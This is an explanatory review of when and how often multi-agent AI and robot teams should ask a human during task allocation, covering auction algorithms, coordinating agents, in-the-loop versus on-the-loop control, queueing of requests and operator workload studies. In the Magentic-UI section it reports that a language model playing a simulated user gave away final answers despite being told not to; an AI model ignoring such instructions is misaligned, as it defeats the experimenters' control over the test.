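# When and how often to involve humans in task allocation for multi-agent AI teams

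## Task allocation in agent teams and the points at which a person can be asked

An agent team is a group of agents that share a body of work. The agents may be robots, simulated vehicles or programs that run on language models. Task allocation is the decision about which agent does which task, and in what order. Software or a person can make that decision alone, or the two can share it. Sharing it raises the question of when, and how often, the software should ask the person. The person may have information that the software lacks, but each request takes some of the person's attention, and agents may stand idle while they wait for an answer.

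*Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams* (Ali, Tilbury and Robert, 2022) reviews methods of allocating tasks in teams of people and robots. Many match the abilities a task requires to those of each agent, and some also weigh availability, workload and fatigue. Ali and colleagues think a robot could plausibly allocate tasks in a structured setting where the tasks are familiar. Where tasks are often new or have serious consequences, they suggest that the robot should perhaps only recommend an allocation or leave the decision to a person.

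In a small example, three survey drones must inspect four sites on one straight road after a flood: a bridge at kilometre 2, a clinic at kilometre 6, a school at kilometre 12 and a pumping station at kilometre 19. Drone A starts at kilometre 0, drone B at kilometre 10 and drone C at kilometre 20. Each flies one kilometre a minute and can take on at most two sites. A visit earns 20 points, minus one for each minute before the drone arrives, and inspections take no time. The allocator must choose among 144 ways to cover the four sites, counting different visit orders separately.

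### Allocation by bidding

One computer could score all 144 plans and pick the best. But with more drones and sites there are soon too many plans to score, and a fleet in the field may lose its link to that computer. Market-based allocation avoids both problems by having the agents bid for tasks. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced one such method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Engineers still use it, and *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites.

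The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the building phase, each drone plans alone. It tries each site at every position in the visiting order, adds the site that would raise the plan's score most, and repeats until it reaches its limit. The drone's bid for a site is the site's marginal gain, which is the amount it adds to the score.

In the conflict phase, neighbouring drones exchange bids, and the highest bidder for each site keeps it. A drone that loses a site also drops any sites it added later, because it calculated its bids for those assuming it would keep the lost site. The drones repeat the build and conflict phases until nothing changes.

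In one example round, drone A gains 18 points from the bridge, two minutes away, more than it would from any other site. The clinic is four minutes further along the road and adds 14. Drone B starts with the school, for 18. If it flew to the clinic first, it would earn 16 there but reach the school eight minutes late. If it visits the clinic after the school, it earns 12 and loses no points at the school, so it bids 12 for the clinic. Drone C bids 19 for the pumping station and 12 for the school.

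| Drone | First bid | Second bid | Keeps after the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | bridge, 18 | clinic, 14 | bridge and clinic |
| B | school, 18 | clinic, 12 | school |
| C | pumping station, 19 | school, 12 | pumping station |

Drones B and C now have room for another site each, but neither can beat a standing bid, so the allocation is final. It earns 69 points, the highest score of the 144 plans. Drone B starts nearer to the clinic than drone A but loses it, because drone B's bid measures what the clinic would add to a plan that already contains the school.

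Each vehicle computes its bids from its own state and needs to know only the other vehicles' bids, not their positions (Cummings, How and colleagues, *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*). In their implementation, four simulated vehicles could plan ten tasks in less than a second. If messages can get from every vehicle to every other, directly or through neighbours, the algorithm always ends without two vehicles on the same task. Choi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best plan. Their proofs assume that a task never becomes more valuable to an agent because the agent has taken on other work.

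### Allocation by a coordinating agent

The drones start from a list of sites that somebody has already written. In a team of language-model agents, a coordinating agent often has to write the task list first. This agent, usually called the lead, planner or orchestrator, receives a job in ordinary language, splits it into subtasks and assigns them.

Suppose the county wants a damage report from three such agents. The coordinator might split the work into four parts: collect the inspection records, estimate repair costs, check the insurance terms, and write the report once the other parts are ready. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan like this as a graph, in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows that one subtask needs another's results. The paper's planner assigns the subtasks to four agents, one each for code, mathematics, search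 and commonsense questions.

These teams have no single equivalent of the marginal gain. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the coordinator picks a worker for each subtask from profiles that list abilities, running cost and tools. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner divides the work without regard to which workers exist and another component chooses the workers, so developers do not have to retrain the planner when the pool of workers changes.

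Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's coding tool in which the lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next open one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Claiming favours whichever agent is free, which may not be the one best suited to the task.

Much then depends on how the coordinator words its instructions. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, each agent under the lead agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. An early version of the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One agent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Drones that plan to visit the same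 site discover the conflict when they next exchange bids, but agents with loosely worded instructions can duplicate each other's research without any such signal.

### Where a person can enter

The first point at which a person can be asked comes before any tasks are allocated, when the person states the goals, including which sites matter, what counts as finished and what the agents must not do. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose coordinator directs language-model agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. If the user's task is unclear, the coordinator asks a question before it drafts a plan.

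An agent can also discover later that it lacks information it needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One has to produce a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use. The other is working on a checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Neither question is about who does what, but a stalled agent delays every task that depends on its own, and tasks may have to be reallocated as a result.

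In the flood example, suppose only the county's duty officer has heard that inspecting the clinic is useless after the first five minutes. Drone A needs six minutes. Once the officer enters the deadline, the algorithm assigns the clinic to drone B, which flies there first and reaches the school only at minute ten, for a total of 63 points. Drone C could have reached the school at minute eight, which would raise the total to 65. But the algorithm keeps the bid of 18 that drone B made for the school before taking on the clinic, and this beats drone C's bid of 12. A person looking at the map could notice this and reassign the school to drone C.

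Such a correction is easiest at approval, when the plan is complete and nobody has acted on it. In Mozannar and colleagues' prototype, the user can edit the plan's steps, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. But approval does not always involve a person. In the agent teams that Anthropic documents, a teammate can submit a plan to the lead, and the software approves it immediately, without review. The person sees requests for permission to take particular actions, but not that plan.

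After a failure, somebody has to reassign the work. In the system by He and colleagues, the person can give a subtask to a different agent, edit it, or ask the planner to redo a selected part of the graph and leave the rest unchanged. In Claude Code's teams, the person can send a stuck teammate new instructions or start a replacement. Mozannar and colleagues wanted as few interruptions as possible, so they instructed their coordinator to ask the user for help only after other agents had failed. They arrived at that rule by informal trial and note that there is no ground truth for when to interrupt someone.

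In some of these cases the software sends the person a request, meaning any message asking for a decision, approval, information or help. In others the person steps in unasked. This difference matters for the two standard arrangements of control. A person is "in the loop" if the plan can't proceed until they decide, and "on the loop" if the agents proceed while the person supervises and may intervene.

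*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of an outdoor game about a radioactive cloud. The workers were people with phones, and a software planner put them in pairs and assigned each pair something to rescue. In the on-the-loop version, the planner sent its assignments straight to the players while headquarters watched and could intervene. In the in-the-loop version, headquarters could change the assignments and had to approve them before the players received them.

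If the drones hover while the duty officer reviews the plan, each of the four sites loses a point a minute, so thirty seconds of hovering cancels the two points gained by moving the school to drone C. With the officer on the loop, the drones lose no points to waiting, but they are already flying the worse plan, and a correction may come too late to help. A system can also use both arrangements at once. In OPS-USERS, the test system of Cummings and colleagues, the simulated vehicles divide the work while the operator supervises, but they cannot release a weapon without the operator's approval. Researchers call allocation mixed-initiative when both the person and the algorithm can propose and change assignments.

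### The parts of a request

A request has four parts: notification, waiting, answering, and the person's return to other work. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) describes the timeline from the person's side. An alert arrives while the person is busy with another task. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the new task, during which the person may bring the current task to a sensible stopping point. The resumption lag is the time the person takes to get going again on the old task after the new one ends.

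The agent waits from when it sends the question until the answer arrives. This wait includes the interruption lag, any time the question spends queued behind others, and the time the person takes to answer. The resumption lag affects only the person, unless another agent's question is next in line.

Wang and colleagues separate several of these costs in their mathematical model of language-model agents that share one person. The model assigns one cost to notifying the person, another to the person's time in answering, and a third to every period in which a task remains unfinished. While it waits for an answer, the agent can work on parts of its task that do not depend on the answer or keep searching its records, and it can withdraw the question if it finds what it needs. A withdrawn question incurs the notification cost but not the answering cost. The model has no separate cost for the resumption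 lag.

In that model, doing useful work while waiting never makes the answer less valuable, but for a physical agent it can. Suppose drone B asks the duty officer whether the clinic has a deadline. The drone is four minutes from the clinic and the limit is five, so if it hovers, the answer must arrive within one minute. If it sets off towards the school while it waits, the answer must arrive within thirty seconds, because the drone is flying away from the clinic and would have to fly back.

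It therefore helps to separate the timing of requests from their frequency. Frequency is the number of requests in a given period. Many experiments set it through the prompting interval, the time between two automatic requests to consider a new plan. Timing is when a particular request reaches the person. If drone B asks one question per mission, the frequency is the same whether it asks before take-off or at minute three, but at minute three the officer's answer can no longer save the clinic visit. A request can also come at a good time for the agent but a bad time for the person, such as during an urgent phone call.

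### Measuring the load on the person

Workload is the demand the work places on the person. Researchers measure it by observing the person's behaviour or by asking them how demanding the work is. The most common behavioural measure is utilisation, the share of time the person spends on the tasks the researcher has chosen to count. If the duty officer answers six requests in thirty minutes and spends two minutes on each, utilisation is 12 divided by 30, or 40%.

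That figure stays at 40% whether the six requests come at even intervals or all at once. The officer answers each one straight away if they are evenly spaced, but if they arrive together, the last agent waits ten minutes before the officer starts on its question. Utilisation also leaves out any activity the researcher did not count, which may include watching the map, worrying about a silent drone, or getting back into an interrupted job. It counts easy and hard minutes equally. Percentages from two experiments are comparable only if both counted the same activities.

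NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a questionnaire in which a person rates their own workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think the work went. Researchers usually combine the ratings into one score from 0 to 100. In the original version, the person also compares the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and the score is weighted accordingly. Many researchers skip that step and take a plain average.

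The questionnaire can detect strain that clicks and keystrokes don't reveal. But people usually fill it in after a trial, so it reduces half an hour to one judgement and cannot show which request caused the strain. Handing it out during the trial adds another interruption. The single score can also stay level when time pressure rises and physical demand falls, and two people may use the same scale differently.

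Neither measure records how long the agents waited, so an experimenter has to log that separately. Evaluations of language-model systems often don't record even the human effort. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations focus on the agents' accuracy and lack standard measures of the time and effort people put into feedback.

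## What human judgement adds to an automated allocation

In the flood example, the algorithm gave the clinic to drone A because nobody had entered the five-minute deadline. More computing time would not have helped. Cummings and colleagues call automated planners brittle because they can weigh only the quantities that their designers thought of in advance and expressed as numbers. The scoring rule also stays fixed while the situation changes. And a planner ranks one plan above another even when it scores only 1% higher and the people who want the work done would be equally happy with either.

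### The OPS-USERS test system

Planners also look only a short way ahead, because looking further takes too long. In OPS-USERS, a simulated vehicle with time to spare before its next task searches for hidden targets. Its software compares possible paths and picks the one most likely to reveal something new. If the vehicle could go three ways at each waypoint, there would be 81 paths of four waypoints and 59,049 paths of ten. The software has to plan once a second, so it looks only four waypoints ahead. The vehicle can therefore keep searching nearby ground and miss a more promising area further away.

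The software also has a limited picture of where targets might be. It divides the map into cells and gives each one a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle's sensor covers part of a cell, the software multiplies the probability by the fraction the sensor missed, so a 40% chance drops to 20% once the vehicle has seen half the cell. Between observations, the probability spreads into neighbouring cells at a speed that somebody estimated before the mission. The model assumes that targets do not react to the vehicles, so it cannot account for an operator's suspicion that a target has seen a drone and gone into hiding.

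OPS-USERS lets the operator act on such a suspicion without steering the vehicles. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles bid for them. If the operator right-clicks on a neglected part of the map and creates a search task there, the vehicles have to divide their work again to include it. The operator also labels each target the vehicles find as hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The software handles all refuelling.

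When the software finds a plan that it predicts will do at least 10% better than the current one, a button flashes green. The button opens a screen that compares the two schedules and lists any tasks the new one leaves out. The operator can drag an omitted task into the plan, but the software rejects it if the vehicles lack the time or fuel. The vehicles keep following their old task list until the operator approves a new one.

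### What the operators improved

Cummings and colleagues gave 31 people half an hour of training, then three ten-minute missions each. Each person supervised two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone, which had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. For experimental control, the green button lit up at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission.

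The published comparison uses only nine of the 31 participants. These nine followed the instructions to look at new plans when the system prompted them, and they changed about 30% of those plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or most of the time and performed significantly worse.

The comparison "without" human judgement still needed a person to authorise the weapons. One operator ran 27 missions, opened the schedule screen at every prompt, accepted every proposed plan, usually within half a second, and never created a search task. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of changing plans and adding searches, but not the value of each separately or of having an operator at all.

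The nine collaborating operators found over 20% more targets than the obedient one at every prompting interval, and up to 50% more overall. They also searched up to 30% more ground, but only when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds. With prompts every 120 seconds, the vehicles had more spare time for searching, and the difference in area was no longer significant. The nine still found many more targets in those missions, so their advantage can't have come only from covering more ground. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were better at judging where to look and when to go back.

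Two other measures did not improve. The software kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time, and the researchers could not detect a human contribution. Tracking depends on fast calculations about when each target needs another visit, and an operator could help only indirectly, by finding targets that the vehicles had lost. The number of hostile targets destroyed was also about the same. Once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it by a simple rule until permission to fire arrived, so there was little that human judgement could improve.

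The 50% gain is therefore the largest on the measure that improved most, among the participants who cooperated best. The average gain over all 31 participants must have been smaller. Cummings and colleagues do not compare the other 22 participants with the obedient operator, but they cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation made the whole system perform worse.

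### Search-and-rescue robots with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison with real robots, which, unlike simulated vehicles, can get caught on fences. The robots had to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The researchers' system had tied for the top score in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition run by the US defence research agency. The robots bid among themselves for exploration tasks. An operator could mark priority areas, give a robot a waypoint or drive it by hand.

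The study covers 16 missions. Four were earlier cave runs that all had an operator, so the comparison uses the other 12, which form six pairs. In each pair, an expert operator first ran a 30-minute mission with full control, and the robots then explored the same course without human direction. Most missions used three robots, but one pair used four. Even in the autonomous missions, the operator had to confirm every object the robots reported, because their detectors raised so many false alarms.

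Each course held 16 objects. The mission records give these scores within the time limit:

| Pair of missions | With an operator directing | Robots exploring alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The totals are 90 objects with an operator's directions and 79 without. Robinson and colleagues report 90 and 81, apparently counting two objects from an autonomous mission that came in after time ran out. Seven of the eleven extra objects come from one pair of missions, in which a new obstacle had narrowed a passage. According to the operator who watched the autonomous mission, one robot got through but did not go on, because the software generated no task on the far side. The operator thought a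 couple of waypoints would probably have fixed this. In three of the six pairs, the operator's directions made no difference to the final score.

Directed teams covered about 11% more unique ground than autonomous teams and found their first object in 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, against 3 minutes 2 seconds. They had two safety stops and the autonomous teams had three, which is too few to support a conclusion. Operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes of each mission. More often, they sent robots towards areas that seemed likely to hold objects, or chose which type of robot should go where. For example, one operator preferred to send the four-legged robots into the tunnel because it had many side branches.

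Intervention also did harm. During a separate cave run, operators who did not trust the software took manual control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. On the third course, one autonomous team found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the directed team had. Operators took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a detection while they were directing robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had nothing to direct. Part of that gap may come from the order of the missions, because the operator had already seen where the objects were by the second one.

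After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they would step in less often in future. They had evidently sometimes intervened because they underestimated the robots.

### The gain depends on who answers

Both of those operators had taken part in about a hundred earlier runs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people with a wider range of experience, using a simulator of the same kind of tracked robot. There was only one robot, so nobody had to allocate tasks between agents, but the study shows how much the quality of help can vary.

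Participants watched the robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured how much ground the robot covered.

The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the five experienced operators or the eleven people of intermediate experience than it did alone. Help from the eleven novices brought no significant increase, and some of their waypoints made things worse. Novices tended to step in early, when the robot paused or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover by itself, and their waypoints directed it away from the trouble. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel where it was liable to get stuck.

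The novices didn't seem to realise this. On average, they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediates, although only 19 of the 27 people answered the question. A system that sent its requests to whoever felt most confident would often ask a novice.

In another scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It explored efficiently until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel that it had already covered over a short one that it hadn't. Only a few participants caught that mistake. The limit of one intervention may have counted against them, since anyone who placed an early waypoint had none left to correct it. The ranking of the groups is plausible, but the exact significance levels deserve little weight because there were only five experienced operators and the tests treat each person's four scenarios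 as independent observations.

### Simulated users for language-model agents

Mozannar and colleagues made such a comparison for teams of language-model agents in their work on Magentic-UI. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The agents first worked alone, then with another language model playing the user. This simulated user commented on the plan before work began, helped when the coordinating agent asked, and supplied a final answer if the agents failed to produce one.

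The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model than theirs. They completed 51.9% when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. In this small comparison, giving the simulated user information about the task helped more than giving it a stronger model.

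The coordinator asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger user and 10% with the informed one, usually only once or twice per task. These requests can't explain the whole improvement, because the user also gave feedback on plans, and in 18% of tasks the informed user supplied the final answer instead of the agents. Mozannar and colleagues had instructed this user not to give answers away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. They do not report how much each kind of help contributed.

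They describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. But the value could also be lower, because a real user seldom has a written solution and may be busy, misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Stronger models fail less often, so a user would have less to fix.

Two direct comparisons of simulated and real users suggest that Magentic-UI's gains could be quite different with real people, although neither study tested the allocation of work within a team. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*,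 Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for everyday jobs, such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Many of them edited the plan to suit their own preferences, which a benchmark with one correct answer per question cannot measure. The agents priced the aquarium tickets on the assumption that the user did not live in Washington State, an error that a resident can spot immediately. But human review also let errors through, as when one participant noticed that the agents were not using the aquarium's official website and accepted the result anyway. The study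 did not measure whether human involvement made the results more accurate or saved time.

### When an answer improves the plan

Suppose the duty officer has only heard a rumour about the clinic's deadline. If the officer doesn't enter the deadline, drone A reaches the clinic at minute six. That plan earns 69 points if there is no deadline, but only 55 if there is one, because the visit to the clinic is then worthless. If the officer enters the deadline, the algorithm produces the plan that earns 63 points, whether or not the rumour is true. So entering the deadline gains eight points if the rumour is true and loses six if it is false.

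Let *p* be the probability that the rumour is true. The expected gain, before counting the officer's time or any delay, is

8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 6.

This is positive when *p* is above about 43%. If the officer also moves the school to drone C, the new plan earns 65 points. The change then gains ten points if the rumour is true and loses four if it is false, so the officer needs to be right only about 29% of the time. An operator who is good at repairing plans can therefore act on weaker information.

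Information that would not change the plan adds nothing to the score, however reliable it is. If the clinic's deadline were ten minutes, for example, drone A would already meet it, so learning of the deadline would not change the plan. Adding a task that no vehicle has the fuel to reach would not help either, and neither would learning of the deadline when every drone is already too far away to meet it.

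The value of an answer also depends on how well the agents would do without it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot's software to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it is likely to make after human help. Under one of the simpler rules they test, the robot asks for help only when it is predicted to make little progress alone and enough progress after help. A robot stuck at a narrow gap might therefore ask for help if an experienced operator were watching but not if a novice were, because the predicted progress after a novice's help might be too low.

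## How requests load the person who answers them

Even a good answer may not be worth the time it takes. The person spends time answering and then getting back into other work, and agents may be waiting meanwhile. Doubling the number of similar questions doubles the time needed to answer them, but waiting time grows much faster because each question can also delay the ones behind it.

### The queue in front of the person

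Suppose the duty officer answers questions from several agents. Each agent asks four times an hour, and an answer takes two minutes on average, so each agent adds eight minutes of work to the officer's hour. Questions arrive at random. Answer times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are long. If *u* is the officer's utilisation, the average time before the officer starts on a question is

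wait = answer time × *u* / (1 − *u*).

| Agents | Utilisation | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40% | 1 min 20 s |
| 4 | 53% | 2 min 17 s |
| 5 | 67% | 4 min |
| 6 | 80% | 8 min |
| 7 | 93% | 28 min |

The seventh agent adds eight minutes of work an hour, the same as each of the others, but it more than triples the wait because it cuts the officer's spare time for clearing a backlog from twelve minutes an hour to four. Eight agents would bring 64 minutes of work every hour, so the queue would grow throughout the shift.

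The formula assumes that the officer has no other duties, takes questions one at a time, and never tires or loses time between them. It gives a long-run average, and with seven agents the queue would need many hours to build up to it. The waits also depend on how much answer times vary, and would be half as long if every answer took exactly two minutes.

The least realistic assumption is that agents keep asking questions while they wait. Under it, seven agents have an average of 13 questions waiting, so some must have more than one in the queue. If each agent instead stops until it has its answer, then works for 15 minutes on average before asking again, the officer is busy 72% of the time and the mean wait is only about two and a half minutes. But the queue is shorter because stopped agents don't ask questions. Each agent is idle for 23% of its time, compared with 12% if it were the only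 one the officer had to answer.

An agent can also wait because the person has not noticed that it needs anything. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimated how many simulated drones one person could supervise. Their estimates dropped by up to 67% when they included the time drones spent waiting. Most of that time came from lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer knew what was going on. Even when the automation handled everything except unusual cases, waits of this kind cut the estimate by 36%.

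These lapses get worse when the person is busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that vehicles waited longer for an operator's attention when the operator's utilisation was high. Their simulation of a person working through a queue of tasks predicted the experimental data better once it included this effect. The table is therefore probably too optimistic for the officer with six or seven agents.

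### Switching back to other work

If the officer needs an extra 15 seconds per question to recall what the agent was doing, the average question takes two and a quarter minutes. With six agents, utilisation rises from 80% to 90% and the wait grows from 8 minutes to about 20. With seven agents, questions arrive faster than the officer can answer them.

The time lost in switching depends partly on when the question arrives. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) tested this with 50 people who did computer tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding numbers, reading a passage or filling in a form. Now and then a second task of about 20 seconds appeared, in which the person had to choose a headline for a news item or decide whether to trade a share. It appeared in the middle of a main task for half the people and between two main tasks for the other half. Both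 groups did the same work, so the difference between them came from the timing.

The people who were interrupted partway through the main tasks took 3% to 27% longer to finish them and made twice as many errors. They reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. The tasks were much shorter and simpler than supervising a team of agents, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its exact size.

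Some breaks between steps are better moments to interrupt a person than others. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) used earlier measurements of pupil size to compare the breaks at which people's mental workload was lowest and highest. In a document-editing task, the best moment was after the last edit, before the user went to save the file, and the worst was after the user had placed the cursor but before they typed the change. Twelve people took an average of 2.1 seconds to resume their work after interruptions at the best moments, 6.7 seconds at the worst and 5.7 seconds at random ones. The difference between the worst and random moments was not statistically significant.

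The few seconds saved may understate the benefit, because this measure stops at the first useful click or keystroke, when the person may still be trying to remember what they had in mind. In *Oasis* (2010), Iqbal and Bailey cite field studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to recover and resume interrupted work. Their Oasis software monitors what a computer user is doing and holds notifications until a suitable break. For a programmer, switching from editing code to testing it is a small break, and leaving the project for a media player is a large one. Interruptions are less disruptive at larger breaks, but an agent may have to wait longer for one.

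In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), Iqbal and Bailey report that people felt less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breaks than when they came immediately. Their software detected breaks reasonably well but was worse than expected at telling large ones from small ones. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises the wider research as showing that interruptions at natural breaks disrupt people less, while badly timed ones raise the workload they report.

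Two recent studies of AI coding assistants fit this pattern, although each assistant worked with one programmer and neither study involved allocating tasks within a team. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day field study in which programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared when they committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), but only 31% of those that appeared after they had just declined an edit by the AI. The suggestions also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

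*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports that intervening at the boundaries between subtasks was the most effective approach overall, except at the end of a block of code. Programmers finish blocks so often that the assistant interrupted them too much, and they ignored about half of its signals. Interrupting at natural breaks is only useful if the software skips some of them.

Holding a question for a better moment saves the person's time but makes the agent wait longer for an answer. A coding agent with other work to do may lose nothing by waiting, but drone B could reach the clinic too late.

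### Accuracy under load

A busy person may also give worse answers, which reduces the benefit of asking. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed a method that accounts for this when deciding how many cases to send to a person. In their study, one program and one operator classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or harmless. The operator made the final decision on any object the program referred.

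The program estimates the probability that each object is hostile. It then calculates a referral index for each object, which is the expected loss if the program decides minus the expected loss if the operator decides. The operator's expected loss depends on how many objects the operator receives. For each possible number of referrals, the program adds up that many of the highest indices. It refers the set of objects with the largest sum.

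In their experiment, the penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for labelling a harmless one hostile. If an object has a 40% chance of being hostile, the expected penalty is 4.8 points whether the program calls it harmless (0.4 × 12) or hostile (0.6 × 8). An operator who correctly followed the instructions would catch 87% of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6% of harmless ones, which reduces the expected penalty for this object to about 0.8 points. Referring it to the operator therefore saves about 4 points. Referring an object with only a 5% chance of being hostile saves less than 0.2 points, because the program would probably label it correctly anyway.

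Kaza and colleagues approximated the operator as taking 12 seconds per object, or ten objects in a two-minute round. The software randomly labels any referred objects the operator doesn't reach. If the program refers ten doubtful objects, it saves about 40 points. If it also refers five easy ones, a third of all 15 objects get a random label, and the total saving drops to about 21. Referring the easy objects gains almost nothing and takes the operator's time away from the doubtful ones.

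Real operators came fairly close to this approximation. In the first experiment, people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round, and their rates of catching hostile objects and mislabelling harmless ones were within 0.1 of the predicted rates. But part of the loss came from the experiment's design, which labelled unfinished objects at random and so got about half of them wrong. Overload would do less damage in a system that left unfinished cases to the program. Kaza and colleagues also excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks, and the load may well have affected these people most.

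The second experiment compared two ways of choosing which objects from a batch of 30 to send to the operator. One always sent seven at random, and the other used the referral index and rarely sent more than nine. Decision costs were significantly lower with the index among the 14 participants whose data the researchers kept. Both methods accounted for the operator's limits when setting the number of objects, so the result mainly shows the benefit of sending the right ones. In simulations, a version that used the index but always sent the same number did almost as well as one that varied it. Designers may therefore lose little by giving the operator a steady load.

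### Too much work and too little

A common rule for supervisory control is that performance drops once the operator is busy more than 70% of the time. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) cites several earlier works for this rule. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight at a time and performed significantly worse with 16. But three loads are too few to show whether performance falls sharply at 70% or declines gradually from some lower point.

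In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 students the same three missile loads and could not confirm earlier estimates of how load affects performance. Their result counts against a fixed limit on the number of missiles, but it doesn't show whether the share of time a person is busy is a better guide.

In the queue example, the mean wait rises from 3 minutes at 60% utilisation to 4 minutes 40 seconds at 70% and 8 minutes at 80%, with no sudden jump at 70%. How long a wait is acceptable depends on the agents. To keep the mean wait to one minute, the officer must be busy no more than a third of the time. If the agents lose nothing by waiting ten minutes, 80% may be fine. The 70% rule is a reasonable warning for people who supervise vehicles or missiles, but there is little reason to expect the same number to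 apply to someone who reviews plans from language-model agents.

Too little work could also be a problem, because a bored supervisor may not notice when something needs attention. Hart tested this with OPS-USERS, the system that Cummings and colleagues used for their ten-minute missions. Hart's mission lasted four hours and had only four targets, and the vehicles moved a tenth as fast. The participants sat in groups of three, each with their own vehicles, and had snacks, magazines and internet access.

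The mission required the 30 participants with complete data to be busy only 1.9% of the time, but they raised this to 11.4% by finding extra things to do, such as creating search tasks and reviewing schedules. Video recordings showed that they were still distracted 44% of the time. They gave the mission their full attention only 34% of the time, and this share fell over the first three hours before levelling off.

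It is less clear that boredom harmed the results. People who paid more attention tended to score better on finding and destroying targets, but the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. The best performer was fully attentive 75% of the time. The runner-up spent much of the session debating politics with another participant, but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. Three of the eight top performers were less attentive than average.

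Hart also compared the scores with those from the earlier, shorter missions, in which people had been busy 30% to 70% of the time. The long, quiet missions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of Hart's participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had done in the earlier missions, while five destroyed none. The comparison is rough, because Hart's participants had two hostile targets to destroy in four hours and the earlier participants had five in ten minutes. Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily reduce performance.

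*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a review by Hussein and Abbass (2018), states more firmly that both very low and very high workload can make people perform worse. People with too little to do become onlookers and are less able to step in when the automation fails. Hart's scores can't confirm or rule this out, because they measured how well people found, tracked and destroyed targets, not how well they handled a failure.

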